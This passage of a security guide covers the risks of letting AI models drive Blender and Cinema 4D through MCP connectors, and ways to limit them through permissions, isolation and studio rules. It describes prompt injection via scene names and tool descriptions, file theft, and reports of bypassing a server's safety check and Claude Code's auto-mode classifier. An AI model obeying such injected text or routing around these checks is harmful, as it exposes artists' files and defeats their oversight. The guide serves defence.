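A Python tag in a Cinema 4D scene can carry an attacker's code in the same way. By default, mcp-cinema4d stops the model from creating or editing these tags, but it doesn't block tags already in a downloaded scene. The model can open or import such a scene with tools that are on by default.

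Scenes for 3ds Max, Autodesk's 3D program, can also contain scripts, and Autodesk's *Safe Scene Script Execution* describes a feature that blocks unsafe commands in them. The feature's warning names the command but not where it is in the scene, and a warning doesn't prove that the file is malicious. Files without scripts can also be dangerous. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-34642* (2026) records a memory error in After Effects 26.0, 25.6.4 and earlier versions that could let a malicious file run code when the user opened it. Script settings wouldn't prevent this, so the user has to update the program.

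### The port between server and add-on

The MCP server and the add-on usually run in separate programs and exchange messages through a port, a numbered address at which a program waits for connections. The mcp-for-blender add-on requires no password, so an attacker who controls another program on the computer can send Python code directly to it. This code bypasses the client, so no approval prompt appears and the conversation contains no record of it, though the artist might see an object move.

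A malicious program already running under the artist's account gains little from an open port, because it can read the artist's files anyway. The port is more useful to an attacker with fewer permissions, such as someone with another account on a shared workstation. Koi's *command injection flaw in framelink figma mcp server* identifies browser extensions and other devices on the local network as other possible sources of attack. A browser normally keeps extensions away from the rest of the computer, but an extension that can reach a local server can act through it.

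Imperva's *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server* describes how a web page could reach a local server through "DNS rebinding". The attacker gets someone to visit a website, then changes the address behind the site's name to that of the visitor's own computer. The browser still treats the local server as part of the website and lets the page send requests to it. This works on servers that accept web requests. The mcp-for-blender add-on expects plain JSON messages instead, so an attack there is more likely to come from another program than from a web page.

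Another AI agent on the same machine could also send the commands. The forum post *Is it just me or are developers not doing enough risk assessment* examines a community server for the game engine Unity and describes an assistant that reads a malicious email. If the assistant can make web requests, the email could direct it to send commands to the Unity server, which according to the post accepts them without authentication and can run any C# code. The post also says that the server's safety check looks for only 12 exact pieces of text, and that the error message the model receives includes instructions for turning the check off. The author used AI for the review and asked readers to correct any errors, so these points are worth checking against the server's current code.

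A shared token closes part of this gap. The user generates a long random string and gives it to both the MCP server and the add-on, which then rejects any command that arrives without it. In mcp-cinema4d the token is optional, but its developers strongly recommend it. When it is set, another account or a web page would have to obtain it before sending commands. Malware running under the artist's own account might be able to do so, because the instructions have the user paste the token into the client's settings file. The token does not protect against prompt injection, since the model's calls pass through the real MCP server and carry the right token.

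### Counterfeit and altered connectors

A local connector is somebody else's program, and it runs with the user's own permissions. An attacker who gets an artist to install a counterfeit connector doesn't need to influence the model. The counterfeit could contain a full copy of the real connector, so the artist would see Blender respond normally while the added code copied files.

An artist working from an old tutorial could easily install the wrong package because some have similar names. PyPI's *Control Blender from Claude and other LLMs through the Model Context Protocol* describes a package called blendmcp. Its name is close to blender-mcp, the old name of mcp-for-blender, and the two packages' instructions are almost identical. Nothing suggests that blendmcp is malicious. However, PyPI, where Python developers publish packages, says that it does not audit them. The mcp-cinema4d developers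 list only two official sources: the npm package under the name kumoproductions and the releases page of their GitHub project. They tell users to distrust copies from anywhere else.

A malicious server can also attack through its tool descriptions, which the model reads before it calls any tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) shows that text in a description can change what the model does with other servers. For example, a server that only searches for textures could include an instruction in its description to add the contents of a private file whenever the model uses Blender. The attacker could then use the Blender connector while controlling only the texture server. An artist who looks only at approval prompts would see a request to use Blender and might never see the description that caused it.

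Promptfoo's *mcp tool metadata prompt injection in coding agents* lists Claude Desktop, Cursor and five other products among the systems covered by a study of this attack. Their makers have since released newer versions, so a client's presence on the list is a reason to test it but doesn't show how its current version behaves.

A connector can also change after the user has approved it. The usual settings for the community Blender server name the package without a version number, so a new installation fetches the latest release. When the developers renamed the project, they replaced the old package with a small one that installs and runs mcp-for-blender. This change was harmless, and users did not have to do anything. But an attacker who took over a developer's account could use the same method to deliver different code under a name that users already trust. The user would probably see no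 warning, because the command in the client's settings would not change.

### Published vulnerabilities

A genuine connector can still contain a mistake that an outsider can exploit. Snyk's *Prompt Injection Meets MCP* (2025) explains how such a mistake combines with prompt injection. The injected text leads the model to pass a harmful value to a tool, and the mistake in the tool's code lets that value do more harm. This can undo the protection that typed tools are supposed to give.

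The best-documented case is Framelink's server for Figma, a program for designing apps and websites. Its tools only read designs and download images. If an ordinary web request failed, the server retried by running a command that contained the requested address. It didn't check the address, so someone could add a second command to it and the computer would run both. The server also accepted connections from the whole network by default, so another person on the same public Wi-Fi could use the flaw. Imperva first contacted the maintainers on 8 July 2025. A public code change revealed the problem on 22 July, almost ten weeks before the complete fix on 29 September.

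NVD's *CVE-2026-25546* (2026) describes a similar mistake in a server for the game engine Godot. Any tool that accepted a project path could run other commands, even tools meant only to create a scene or load an image.

The community server for Blender has four published vulnerabilities. VulDB's *Enviar #830486* describes a tool that generates a 3D model from a picture but accepted the path of any file on the computer, so a language model following injected instructions could have sent a private document instead. NVD's *CVE-2026-10662* describes a tool that fetched a ZIP file from any address it was given, which let an attacker send requests from the user's computer. VulnCheck's *BlenderMCP Path Traversal via download_polyhaven_asset API* reports that an asset download could write files outside its own folder and replace a settings file that runs commands later. The finder's report in VulDB's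 *Submit #830728* treats `execute_blender_code` itself as a vulnerability, because it passes the language model's code to Blender unchecked.

The table gives each flaw's number in CVE, a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Severity is scored from 0 to 10, and the two versions of the scoring system, v3 and v4, can give the same flaw very different scores. Most of the scores come from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, as in its *CVE-2026-10661* (2026).

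| Identifier | Server | Cause | Severity | Fix | Score from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53967 | Framelink for Figma | Unchecked web address in a command line | 8.0 (v3) | Version 0.6.3 | Imported record |
| CVE-2026-25546 | Godot MCP | Unchecked project path in a command line | 7.8 (v3) | Version 0.1.1 | INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-10661 | blender-mcp | Any file accepted as a picture | 4.3 (v3), 2.1 (v4) | Patch 5b37be2 | INCIBE |
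| CVE-2026-10662 | blender-mcp | ZIP file fetched from any address | 6.3 (v3), 2.1 (v4) | Patch 5b37be2 | INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-10688 | blender-mcp | Model's code run without checks | 5.5 (v3), 2.0 (v4) | None listed | INCIBE |
| CVE-2026-66004 | blender-mcp | Download can write outside its folder | 5.3 (v3), 6.0 (v4) | Code revision 30a3308 | INCIBE |

The Figma score comes from OSV's *CVE-2025-53967* (2025). Vulners' *CVE-2026-7594* describes a flaw related to the last one in the table, in a server that generates game assets. The caller can supply a file name that points outside the intended folder.

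These scores are a poor guide to what an artist could lose. The code-execution tool has the lowest v4 score in the table, even though anyone who controls the model's output can use it to do whatever the artist's account allows. It also works as its developers intended, so a patch can't remove the risk without removing the tool or restricting it, as safe mode does.

The records for the other Blender flaws list the fixes by code revision, without release numbers. Patch 5b37be2 came from a contributor, so users should check that their installed release includes it. Updating the server does not update the add-on in Blender, which contains the code that carries out the commands. The user has to replace the add-on separately.

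## Setting permissions: which tools the model may use and when it must ask

Permission settings limit the damage from both attacks and mistakes, because a blocked tool stays blocked whatever led the model to call it. They work well for typed tools but are much less effective for a code-execution tool, since one permitted call can do anything the application can.

Telling the model what not to do does not replace setting permissions. In *From Idea to Co-Creation*, Gao and Juluri (2026) describe a research prototype in which agents plan, build and criticise models in Blender. The instructions for writing code include "NEVER delete objects" and tell the model to move unwanted ones 1,000 units aside. That rule is only text in a prompt, and the researchers report that their agents could ignore human guidance. The prototype also lets users switch sets of tools on and off while they work, which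 is a firmer control.

### Scoping a connector in four steps

1. List the tools, with every optional feature set as it will be for the job. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers them, recommends that clients make clear which tools the model can see. A developer can also send the server a `tools/list` request. The list may change over time, so repeat this step after each update.

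2. Sort the tools by what they can change: nothing, the view on screen, the open project, files on disk, or something outside the computer. Put any tool that runs free code in a group of its own.

3. Decide for each tool whether the model may use it freely, must ask first or can't use it at all. Block whatever the job doesn't need, and require approval for changes that are hard to reverse.

4. Test the settings on a scrap scene. Ask the model to do something that should be blocked, then ask it to get the same result another way.

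The official Blender server is a convenient example for sorting tools. *3DHarnessBench* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used version 1.0.0 to test how well models rebuild 3D objects, and it lists the server's 20 tools by family.

| What the tools can change | Tools in the official Blender server | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the project | 7 that summarise the scene or file, 3 that capture the screen or the state of the interface, 3 that look up documentation | Allow |
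| What the artist sees on screen | 4 that jump to another place in the interface | Allow |
| Files on disk | 2 that render an image to a given path | Ask |
| Anything | `execute_blender_code` | Ask or block |

A confidential project may need stricter settings for read-only tools, because whatever the model reads goes to the company that runs it. The rendering tools don't change the scene but could overwrite an existing file.

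Whether a tool's actions can be undone is a good test of how much care it needs. In mcp-cinema4d, according to Claude Code Marketplaces, undo covers most edits but not saving, opening a document, rendering or some menu commands. The developers advise users to review each call to `exec_python`, `call_command`, `save_document` and `import_scene` before approving it, and never to give these tools permanent permission.

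The test in step 4 matters because tools overlap. In mcp-cinema4d, a menu command sent through `call_command`, or a step inside a `batch`, may do the same thing as a blocked tool. A user who has blocked `remove_entity` in the client should ask the model to delete a scrap cube. If the cube disappears, another tool deleted it and needs to be blocked too.

### Settings in the application, the connector and the client

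Maxon put its main controls inside Cinema 4D. Moltenbrey reports that users can turn the whole server on or off, or switch 15 groups of tools individually in the preferences. A few groups should be enough for most jobs. Users who want to keep the model from running arbitrary code can find out which group contains `exec_python` and leave it off.

The mcp-cinema4d connector has its own switches, which are environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts). `C4D_MCP_ENABLE_EXEC_PYTHON` lets the model run any Python code, and must be set for both the MCP server and Cinema 4D. `C4D_MCP_ENABLE_PYTHON_OPS` lets the model create and edit scene elements that contain Python, such as Python tags. With it off, the model can still list, read and remove existing ones. Turning on only the second setting is no safer, because Python tags can also run any code. Any extra copy of Cinema 4D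 that the server launches inherits both settings.

Clients such as Claude and ChatGPT add approval prompts, which usually let the user allow a single call or allow the tool from then on. The names and locations of these settings change between versions. Before relying on them, a user should find out how long a permission lasts and whether the client can hide a tool from the model completely. The prompt should also show the whole input. The specification recommends showing inputs before each call so that the user can catch private data before it is sent, and a user who sees only the first ten lines of a 200-line script could miss it.

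A restriction set in the application or the connector applies to every client, while one set in a client covers only the calls that pass through that client. A second client therefore needs its own settings, and a program that sends commands straight to the add-on's port bypasses client settings altogether. For this reason, blocks should be set as close to the application as possible, and the client's settings should control when the model must ask for permission.

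### What tool annotations can and can't do

A client can better decide when to ask for permission if it knows what a tool does. In MCP, a server's developer can provide this information through labels called tool annotations. The current version of the specification is dated 28 July 2026. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) set out priorities for the next version, including agent identity and security for large organisations.

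In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) explains the four annotations that describe behaviour:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if the developer leaves it out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Listing the objects in a scene |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite, where other tools only add | True | Deleting an object |
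| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False | `set_face_reduction` |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Searching an online asset library |

A client should assume that a tool with no annotations may be destructive. Developers have to use judgement when they fill in the annotations. For example, a renaming tool deletes no geometry, but it overwrites the old name, so `destructiveHint` should stay true.

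Some clients already act on these labels. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI uses them to decide which calls need approval, according to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026). But nothing forces developers to label their servers' tools honestly. A counterfeit texture server could include a tool that uploads private files but is labeled read-only, and a client that skips the prompt for read-only tools would run it without asking. In that case the user would be safer with a client that ignored the labels.

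When the feature was first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide which servers to trust. In practice, most clients treat installing a server as a sign of trust, so they trust a carelessly chosen connector as much as the studio's own. The maintainers recommend that client developers use network controls or sandboxing for anything that needs a guarantee.

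Annotations also describe one tool at a time, but the danger often comes from combining tools. The maintainers' post cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send messages out, which leaves an agent open to data theft. In the apartment scene, the purchased sideboard supplies the untrusted content, and a tool that runs arbitrary Python can supply the other two. Disconnecting every server the job doesn't need is a simple way to avoid such combinations.

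### Authorisation for hosted connectors

A hosted connector acts on an online account, so the user has to sign in and grant it access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) bases this on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets one program act on an account in another without receiving the password. When a client first contacts a protected server, the server refuses the request and can specify the authorisation scope required, which is a named permission such as `files:read`. The client then opens a browser window where the user agrees, receives an access token for that scope and attaches the token to every later request.

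If the model then tries to change a file, the server returns an `insufficient_scope` error that names `files:write`, and the client asks the user for the extra permission. The specification calls this step-up authorisation. It lets a job begin with read-only access, and a server can also leave writing tools off the list the model sees until the user has agreed to them. The token works only with the server it was issued for.

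Authorisation is optional in MCP, and each vendor defines its own scopes. `files:write` could mean one folder or every file in the account, so users have to read the consent page. Scopes also accumulate, because a client that requests a new one should request the earlier ones again too. To return to read-only access after a job, a user may have to disconnect the account and sign in again. A user of the code editor Cursor reported in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026) that the only way to grant the client another scope was to log out completely. Cursor's developers may have fixed this since February, but a client with this fault encourages people to grant every scope at the start.

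Companies can also use a gateway on their own network to allow or refuse a hosted server's tools by name. The gateway can identify the tool because, since July, the new version of the protocol has required requests to hosted servers to include the tool's name in a header (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

None of this applies to a local server that the client starts itself, such as mcp-cinema4d. Under the specification, these servers should not use the authorisation process and should take any credentials from their environment. They can do whatever the user's own account allows.

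### Why per-tool permission fails for free code

All of these controls rely on a tool's name or labels. That is enough for a typed tool such as `set_face_reduction`, whose name indicates what kind of change to expect. But a call to `execute_blender_code` might count the objects in the scene or delete them all. A gateway that reads headers can't tell these calls apart, and a developer who labels the tool accurately can only annotate it as destructive and open-world.

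Blocking a deletion tool also doesn't prevent deletion if the model may run `bpy.data.objects.remove(obj)`. "Always allow" is especially risky for a tool that runs scripts. If the artist chooses it when the model asks to run a script that counts objects, every later script runs without the artist's approval, even one influenced by an instruction in an object's name.

None of the user's three settings works well. Allowing the tool lets the model do everything the tool can do, blocking it may make the job impossible, and having the model ask every time means the user must read Python code to judge each request.

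### Accepting only listed operations

A server can narrow this gap by checking the code itself. Liu and colleagues needed such a check because, in one part of their experiment, the models were supposed to study an object only by looking at it, without reading its measurements. They modified the community Blender server to offer a screenshot tool and a restricted `execute_blender_code`.

The modified server parses each script into an abstract syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the operations in the code, and checks it against a list of approved operations. The list covers view direction, zoom, shading mode and overlays. The server passes the script to Blender only if everything in it is on the list. Seven models used this interface to inspect 100 objects, so a narrow list can still support useful work.

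An approved list works the opposite way from the safe mode in mcp-for-blender, which looks for forbidden code and allows everything else. It refuses any operation the developers didn't think of. The table compares the two approaches on a few lines of code. The last column uses an invented list that permits only renaming.

| Line in the script | No check | Safe mode | List that permits only renaming |
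|---|---|---|---|
| `obj.name = "lampshade_01"` | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| `bpy.data.objects.remove(obj)` | Runs | Runs | Refused |
| `bpy.ops.wm.save_mainfile()` | Runs | Runs | Refused |
| `open("/home/artist/keys.txt")` | Runs | Refused | Refused |

A list of permitted operations is only a partial remedy. It checks the kind of operation but not whether the change makes sense, so a list that permits renaming also permits 400 wrong names. Developers have to extend the list for each new kind of job and keep Python's indirect ways of calling functions out of it. Liu and colleagues built theirs to keep an experiment fair, which is less demanding than resisting an attacker. The check runs in the MCP server, so code that another program sends directly to the add-on would bypass it.

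For the apartment, a list limited to renaming and Decimate modifiers would restrict the model about as much as two typed tools, but the model could still write loops. A reliable checker is harder to write than two tools, so a studio should consider this approach only if its jobs vary too much for typed tools.

### How much approval prompts catch

If a tool stays available to the model, the remaining safeguard is a person who reads each request before allowing it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention.

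The best figures on permission prompts come from Claude Code, which can also control Blender and Cinema 4D through MCP. Its users approve 97 per cent of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That rate alone is little evidence that users approve without checking, because most of the requests were probably safe.

The website Hyrax reports that in a test with dangerous commands, Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053, or 13.6 per cent. They blocked about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more prompts. These were coding commands, and an artist may be better or worse at spotting a harmful Blender script. But someone who can't read Python is unlikely to do better by looking at the code.

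Anthropic has responded by having Claude ask for permission less often. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode, in which Claude makes the permission decisions and safeguards check each action before it runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode became the default in August for the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, but Enterprise customers and API users still have to turn it on. The automatic classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the test.

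The company was testing its own product, but the gap is so large that routine prompts seem weak by comparison. The classifier still let 116 dangerous commands through, and Rehberger's attack, described earlier, usually got past auto mode. A classifier that looks for dangerous actions also probably wouldn't stop a script that mislabels a lampshade as a vase. Automatic review can do some of the security screening, but the artist still has to judge the creative changes.

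The other common approach is a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach whether or not anyone approves its actions. Anthropic calls this safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

### What one approval should cover

Suppose the apartment job uses a typed tool that renames one object per call, and the artist spends five seconds on each prompt (an invented figure). Answering the 400 prompts takes about 33 minutes. Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in 20 after the first 50 prompts, and 350 of the artist's prompts come after that point. Each prompt also shows a single name with no context, so the artist can't see that two chairs in the same set have names in different styles.

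If the model may run any code it writes, it can rename everything in one script. The artist then gets a single permission prompt for 400 changes, and five seconds is too little time to check them before approving. If the script works out the names as it runs, even a careful reader can't tell what `Cube.017` will be called.

A sensible unit of approval lies between these two. It should be a group of changes of one kind that a person can review and reverse as a whole, with every affected object named. Hyrax's report gives some support for this, as Claude Code users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Hyrax concludes that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so the figures don't measure attention directly, but they do show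 that users make real decisions about plans.

An approved plan restricts the model only if the code follows it. The artist can ask for scripts that keep the decisions separate from the code that applies them:

```python
import bpy

names = {
    "Cube.017": "lampshade_floor_lamp",
    "chair_final2": "BG-dining_chair_02",
    # the rest of the batch
}

objects = bpy.data.objects
if len(set(names.values())) != len(names):
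    raise ValueError("Two objects would get the same name")
for old, new in names.items():
    if old not in objects or new in objects:
        raise ValueError(f"Cannot rename {old} to {new}")
for old, new in names.items():
    objects[old].name = new
```

The list at the top contains every artistic decision, and the artist can read it without knowing Python. The code below it stays the same from batch to batch, so someone who knows Python needs to check it once and after that only confirm that it hasn't changed. The script makes all its checks before changing anything, so a bad entry stops the batch before any object is renamed. A suspicious object name, such as the one on the sideboard's drawer handle, would stand out in the left-hand column.

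If each list covers 40 objects and takes two minutes to review (both figures are invented), the artist approves ten lists in 20 minutes. This is faster than answering the 400 prompts, and it lets the artist compare related objects. The `BG-` names deserve the most attention because they determine which objects lose detail in the second half of the job.

A studio that builds its own server can make this arrangement binding. A typed tool could accept the list as data and apply it with the studio's own code, so the model would never write the code that makes the changes. A tool can also pause mid-call to ask the user a question. Under the July version of the protocol, the server replies that it needs input, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer. A renaming tool could compare the list with the open scene and then ask, "Rename 40 objects, including 3 that other files refer to?"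 The database company Supabase plans to use this feature to ask users to confirm queries that would delete data.

### Permissions for the apartment scene

The settings below are for the setup chosen earlier, which uses mcp-for-blender in safe mode on a copy of the scene, followed by a command-line run for the furniture. As before, the invented contract allows the studio to use Claude but no other outside service.

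Before the job, the artist tests the settings on a scrap scene by asking the model to find a chair on Poly Haven and then save the file. The search should fail. The save request should trigger a prompt that shows the whole script, and the artist refuses permission to run it.

| Tool or action | What it can change | Setting | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_scene_info` | Nothing | Allow | Object names may go to Anthropic |
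| `look` | Nothing | Allow | Pictures of the scene may go to Anthropic |
| Report on versions and active services | Nothing | Allow | None |
| Asset search, import and generation (3 tools) | The scene and outside accounts | Block | The services are also off in the add-on |
| Control of usage data (2 tools) | What the connector's developers collect | Block | The artist has turned collection off first |
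| `execute_blender_code` to inspect the scene | Anything that safe mode permits | Ask every time | The script only reads |
| `execute_blender_code` to rename objects | Anything that safe mode permits | Ask every time | One list of up to 40 names, with the agreed code below it |
| Saving from a script | The file on disk | Refuse at the prompt | The artist saves the copy by hand |
| Reducing the furniture's detail | A new file | The artist runs `reduce.py` | The artist has approved the list of 120 pieces and the ratio |
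| Terminal and web access in the client | Anything the user's account can reach | Block | The model needs neither for this job |
| Other connectors | Depends on the connector | Disconnect | Until the job is finished |

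## Keeping the application away from other files, accounts and the network

Blender's developers recommend running their unguarded MCP server in a virtual machine or on a system with no access to sensitive information. Both measures limit what harmful code can access if it runs.

MCP does not isolate the application, so the isolation has to come from the operating system and the network. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) notes that the protocol has no way of isolating services from one another, and points organisations to sandboxing and containment software.

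### What the application can reach

Python running inside Blender has the permissions of the artist's account. On an ordinary workstation, a script can therefore usually reach:

- every project in the artist's folders, plus any studio server or synced cloud folder the artist can write to, where a deletion also affects colleagues
- browser data, login keys for other computers and service keys saved in plug-in settings
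- other programs, including command-line tools that are already signed in to an online account
- the internet and devices on the local network, such as a render farm.

A script normally can't change the operating system without an administrator's password. macOS also asks for permission before an application first opens certain folders, such as Documents, but an artist who keeps projects there has probably already granted it, and the permission also covers scripts running in the application.

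### Four kinds of isolation

The table runs from the weakest option to the strongest, assuming that each is set up properly.

| Option | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Graphics | Licences and plug-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | The artist's private files and saved passwords | Internet, local network, shared drives, ports on the same computer | Full speed | Most licences still work, but some plug-ins need installing again |
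| Container | All files except chosen folders, and the network if switched off | Flaws in the operating system it shares with the host | Can be fast for rendering on Linux, awkward for interactive work | Usually Linux software only, with plug-ins added in advance |
| Virtual machine | The host computer's files, accounts and programs | Network and shared folders, unless the user turns them off | Often slow without its own graphics card | May count as another computer, and some plug-ins may not run |
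| Dedicated computer | Everything stored on the artist's main machine | Network, and any account someone signs in to | Full speed | Needs its own licences and plug-ins, and costs the price of a machine |

A separate user account takes a few minutes to create and keeps the viewport fast, but a script can still send whatever it finds to the internet. Project drives are often open to every account on a machine, so the artist should sign in to the new account and check which files it can open. Accounts also share ports, so the connector should still use a token if it supports one.

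A container runs a program with access only to the files and network connections that the user has chosen. It suits jobs that need no window. An ordinary Linux container can't run Photoshop or Premiere, because neither has a Linux version. Running Blender with `--background` removes the window but leaves every permission in place, so it doesn't isolate the program by itself. Opening a second copy of a program doesn't isolate it either. The extra copies of Cinema 4D that mcp-cinema4d can launch are useful for a heavy test render, but they run under the same account and, according to Claude Code Marketplaces, share one preferences folder with the original.

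A virtual machine has its own operating system, but graphics are usually its main drawback. Most desktop software for virtual machines simulates a simple graphics card, which may be too slow for a large scene or lack features that Blender needs. The user can give the virtual machine a real card, but the host normally can't use that card at the same time, so the workstation needs two. A studio should test its heaviest scene in a virtual machine before committing to one.

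A dedicated computer avoids the graphics problem, and an older workstation may be enough. But it is less isolated than a carefully configured virtual machine if it is connected to the studio's file server and signed in to the artist's cloud storage. Renting a workstation in the cloud gives separation similar to that of a dedicated computer, but it puts the project on another company's servers.

### Where to put the client and the server

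The creative application runs the model's code, so it has to be inside the isolated environment. The client and MCP server can be inside or outside.

If they are outside, the artist's sign-in to the model provider stays away from the model's code. But messages to the add-on must then travel between machines, and in mcp-for-blender that link has no password or encryption, so the artist would need a private network between the two machines or an encrypted tunnel. The mcp-cinema4d plug-in rejects connections from other machines unless the user sets `C4D_MCP_ALLOW_REMOTE`, so that a typo in the address can't expose Cinema 4D to the whole network. A server outside the environment also keeps its access to the host's files, so a flaw like the one that accepted any file as a picture would still matter.

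For most users, it is simpler to put everything inside the environment and sign in to the model with an account that holds no other work. The client should have no terminal or file tools that reach beyond the environment.

### Settings that decide how well it works

1. **Copy the project in.** Sharing the working folder with a virtual machine would let a script delete the originals. The copy needs its linked files too, or textures will be missing.

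2. **Mount source assets read-only.** The model can then use the studio's library without changing it. Keeping the library at the same folder path prevents broken links.

3. **Leave credentials out.** Nobody should sign in to email, cloud storage or a browser profile inside the environment, and the add-on's preferences should contain no service keys. If a job needs an online account, its access should cover that job only. The NSA cites the MCP server for GitHub, a code-hosting service, where users gave tools blanket access to their repositories. Malicious or compromised tools could then copy private material into public ones.

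4. **Block outgoing connections by default.** Install and update everything first, because some connectors download packages when they start. Then allow only the addresses that the job needs, and block the local network as well. An allowed address is still a possible way out. For example, a script could send files to an attacker's own account with the same model provider.

5. **Copy out only the approved result.** A Blender file from the environment may contain a script that the model or a purchased asset put there. On the main machine, the artist should open the file with automatic scripts off and check any code in it before using it.

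The artist can test the settings from Blender's Python console by trying to open a public web page, list a folder on the studio server and write to the asset library. If the settings work, all three attempts should fail.

### Isolating the apartment job

For the renaming, the artist uses a virtual machine containing Blender, mcp-for-blender in safe mode and Claude Desktop. The virtual machine should be able to handle a scene of 400 objects in plain shading. If it can't, the artist can use a spare workstation with the same settings. The firewall allows connections only to the addresses Claude Desktop needs.

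If the model follows the instruction hidden in the name of the sideboard's drawer handle, the script will find almost nothing in the home folder, and the firewall will block its connection to the seller's web address. The script can still ruin the copy of the scene, but not the original.

Reducing the furniture's detail needs neither a model nor a graphics card once the artist has approved `reduce.py`. It can therefore run in a container with no network. This command uses Docker, a common program for running containers, with invented folder and image names:

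```
docker run --rm --network none --user 1000:1000 --env HOME=/tmp \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/apartment/in,dst=/in,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/studio/assets,dst=/studio/assets,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/jobs/apartment/out,dst=/out \
  studio-blender:5.1 \
  blender --background --disable-autoexec --python-exit-code 1 \
  /in/apartment_renamed.blend --python /in/reduce.py
```

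The script can read the scene and the asset library, but it can save permanently only to the `out` folder. If the script fails, the artist empties that folder and runs the command again.

### What the model's provider receives

Isolation keeps a script away from data that the job doesn't need, but it doesn't protect the data the job uses. For example, a hosted model can't rename an object without receiving information about it, so a correctly configured firewall lets that information through.

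The tools determine how much the provider receives. In mcp-cinema4d, the tools that read a scene can return mesh data as well as names and paths, so the provider could also receive the shape of an unreleased product or creature. The pictures that `look` takes in Blender may show an entire set. A file path can also reveal part of the plot, as it would if the apartment's textures came from a folder called `season2/ep07_funeral` (an invented name).

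The artist can avoid some of this. Copying the project to a folder with a neutral name hides its original location, but paths saved inside the file remain. The artist can also replace a few confidential names with codes before the job and restore them afterwards. A typed tool can return only names and sizes, not paths or notes. Disconnecting other connectors also helps, because a client can expose information from one MCP server to another, as the NSA points out.

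The connector's developer may also receive data. Under Blender MCP's *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy*, users who leave data collection on agree to share their prompts, generated code, screenshots and scene metadata. The developer may use these to train AI models or release them in open datasets. According to the terms, data used in either way can't be completely deleted. These terms predate the project's change of name, so users should read the current version.

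### Comparing local models, hosted models and hosted connectors

| Arrangement | What leaves the computer in normal use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Local model with a local connector | Nothing, if outside services and data collection are off | The origin of the model files, and where the client keeps its logs |
| Hosted model with a local connector | The user's requests and whatever the tools return, including pictures | The model provider's terms for the exact plan in use |
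| Hosted connector | The requests, the results and the uploaded files | The terms of both the chatbot's provider and the connector's vendor |

A studio using a hosted model needs to know how long the provider keeps conversations, whether it trains on them and when its staff may read them. The answers can differ between a personal subscription and a business contract with the same company, and sometimes depend on a setting in the user's account. An artist who signs in with a personal account may therefore lose protections the studio negotiated. Some providers agree to keep nothing for certain business customers, but these agreements may exclude some features or let the provider keep data to investigate abuse. The studio should get written confirmation that the agreement covers the client it uses, not just direct access to the model.

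A hosted connector gives a second company, the connector's vendor, its own copy of the material. Deleting a conversation in the chatbot may not delete the file from the vendor's storage.

A local model keeps the scene data in the studio but still needs isolation, because a script it writes can delete files or send them outside the studio as easily as a script from a hosted model can.

### What studios and clients require

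The best-known security rules for film and television vendors come from the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents major studios. The MPA owns the Trusted Partner Network, which assesses vendors against those rules. Participation is voluntary, according to HPA's *Trusted Partner Network Updates Motion Picture Association Content Security Best Practices*, so the rules matter most when a client requires them.

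*Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) MPA Content Security Best Practices v5.3.1* (Secure Controls Framework, 2026) contains the text of that version, dated August 2025. Vendors must have a formal AI security policy and get the client's approval before using an AI application. An accompanying note adds a stricter recommendation: "Only use internally managed and sandboxed LLMs". A studio that sends scene data to Claude with the client's consent would meet the approval requirement but not follow that recommendation.

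The network rules make hosted models harder to use. The MPA wants vendors to separate production networks from office networks and the internet, and to refuse outgoing connections by default. If a production network needs internet access, the MPA recommends allowing specific ports and sending traffic through a proxy server, an intermediary that can filter it. It also prohibits connecting one computer to both kinds of network, so an artist can't plug a second network cable into the workstation to get Claude Desktop online.

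According to AWS, which sells cloud services to studios, the newer AI controls in version 5.3 require vendors to scan pre-trained models and datasets for malicious content. This applies to a model that a studio downloads to run itself. Vendors must also control access to AI applications, log their use and enforce boundaries around content. The MPA requires dedicated systems for transferring material between networks, with malware scanning, approval and logging. A studio that follows these rules can't carry the apartment scene in and out on a USB stick, even if the virtual machine is fully isolated.

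Individual commissioners add their own conditions. Netflix published guidance in August 2025 that requires partners to tell their Netflix contact about any intended use of generative AI, according to Kidscreen's *Netflix releases guidelines for using generative AI in content production* (2025). According to the longer excerpts in TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*, partners may not put unreleased assets, scripts or production images into AI tools without explicit approval, and the tools must not store, reuse or train on production data. The same principles apply to custom workflows that vendors build from several tools or models.

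Although the guidance is mainly about generating media, it would be risky to assume that it doesn't cover renaming furniture. The pictures that `look` sends to the model could count as production images, and on a plain reading of the rule, a provider that keeps conversations for even a few weeks is storing production data. Netflix tells partners who are unsure about any of its principles to ask before going ahead.

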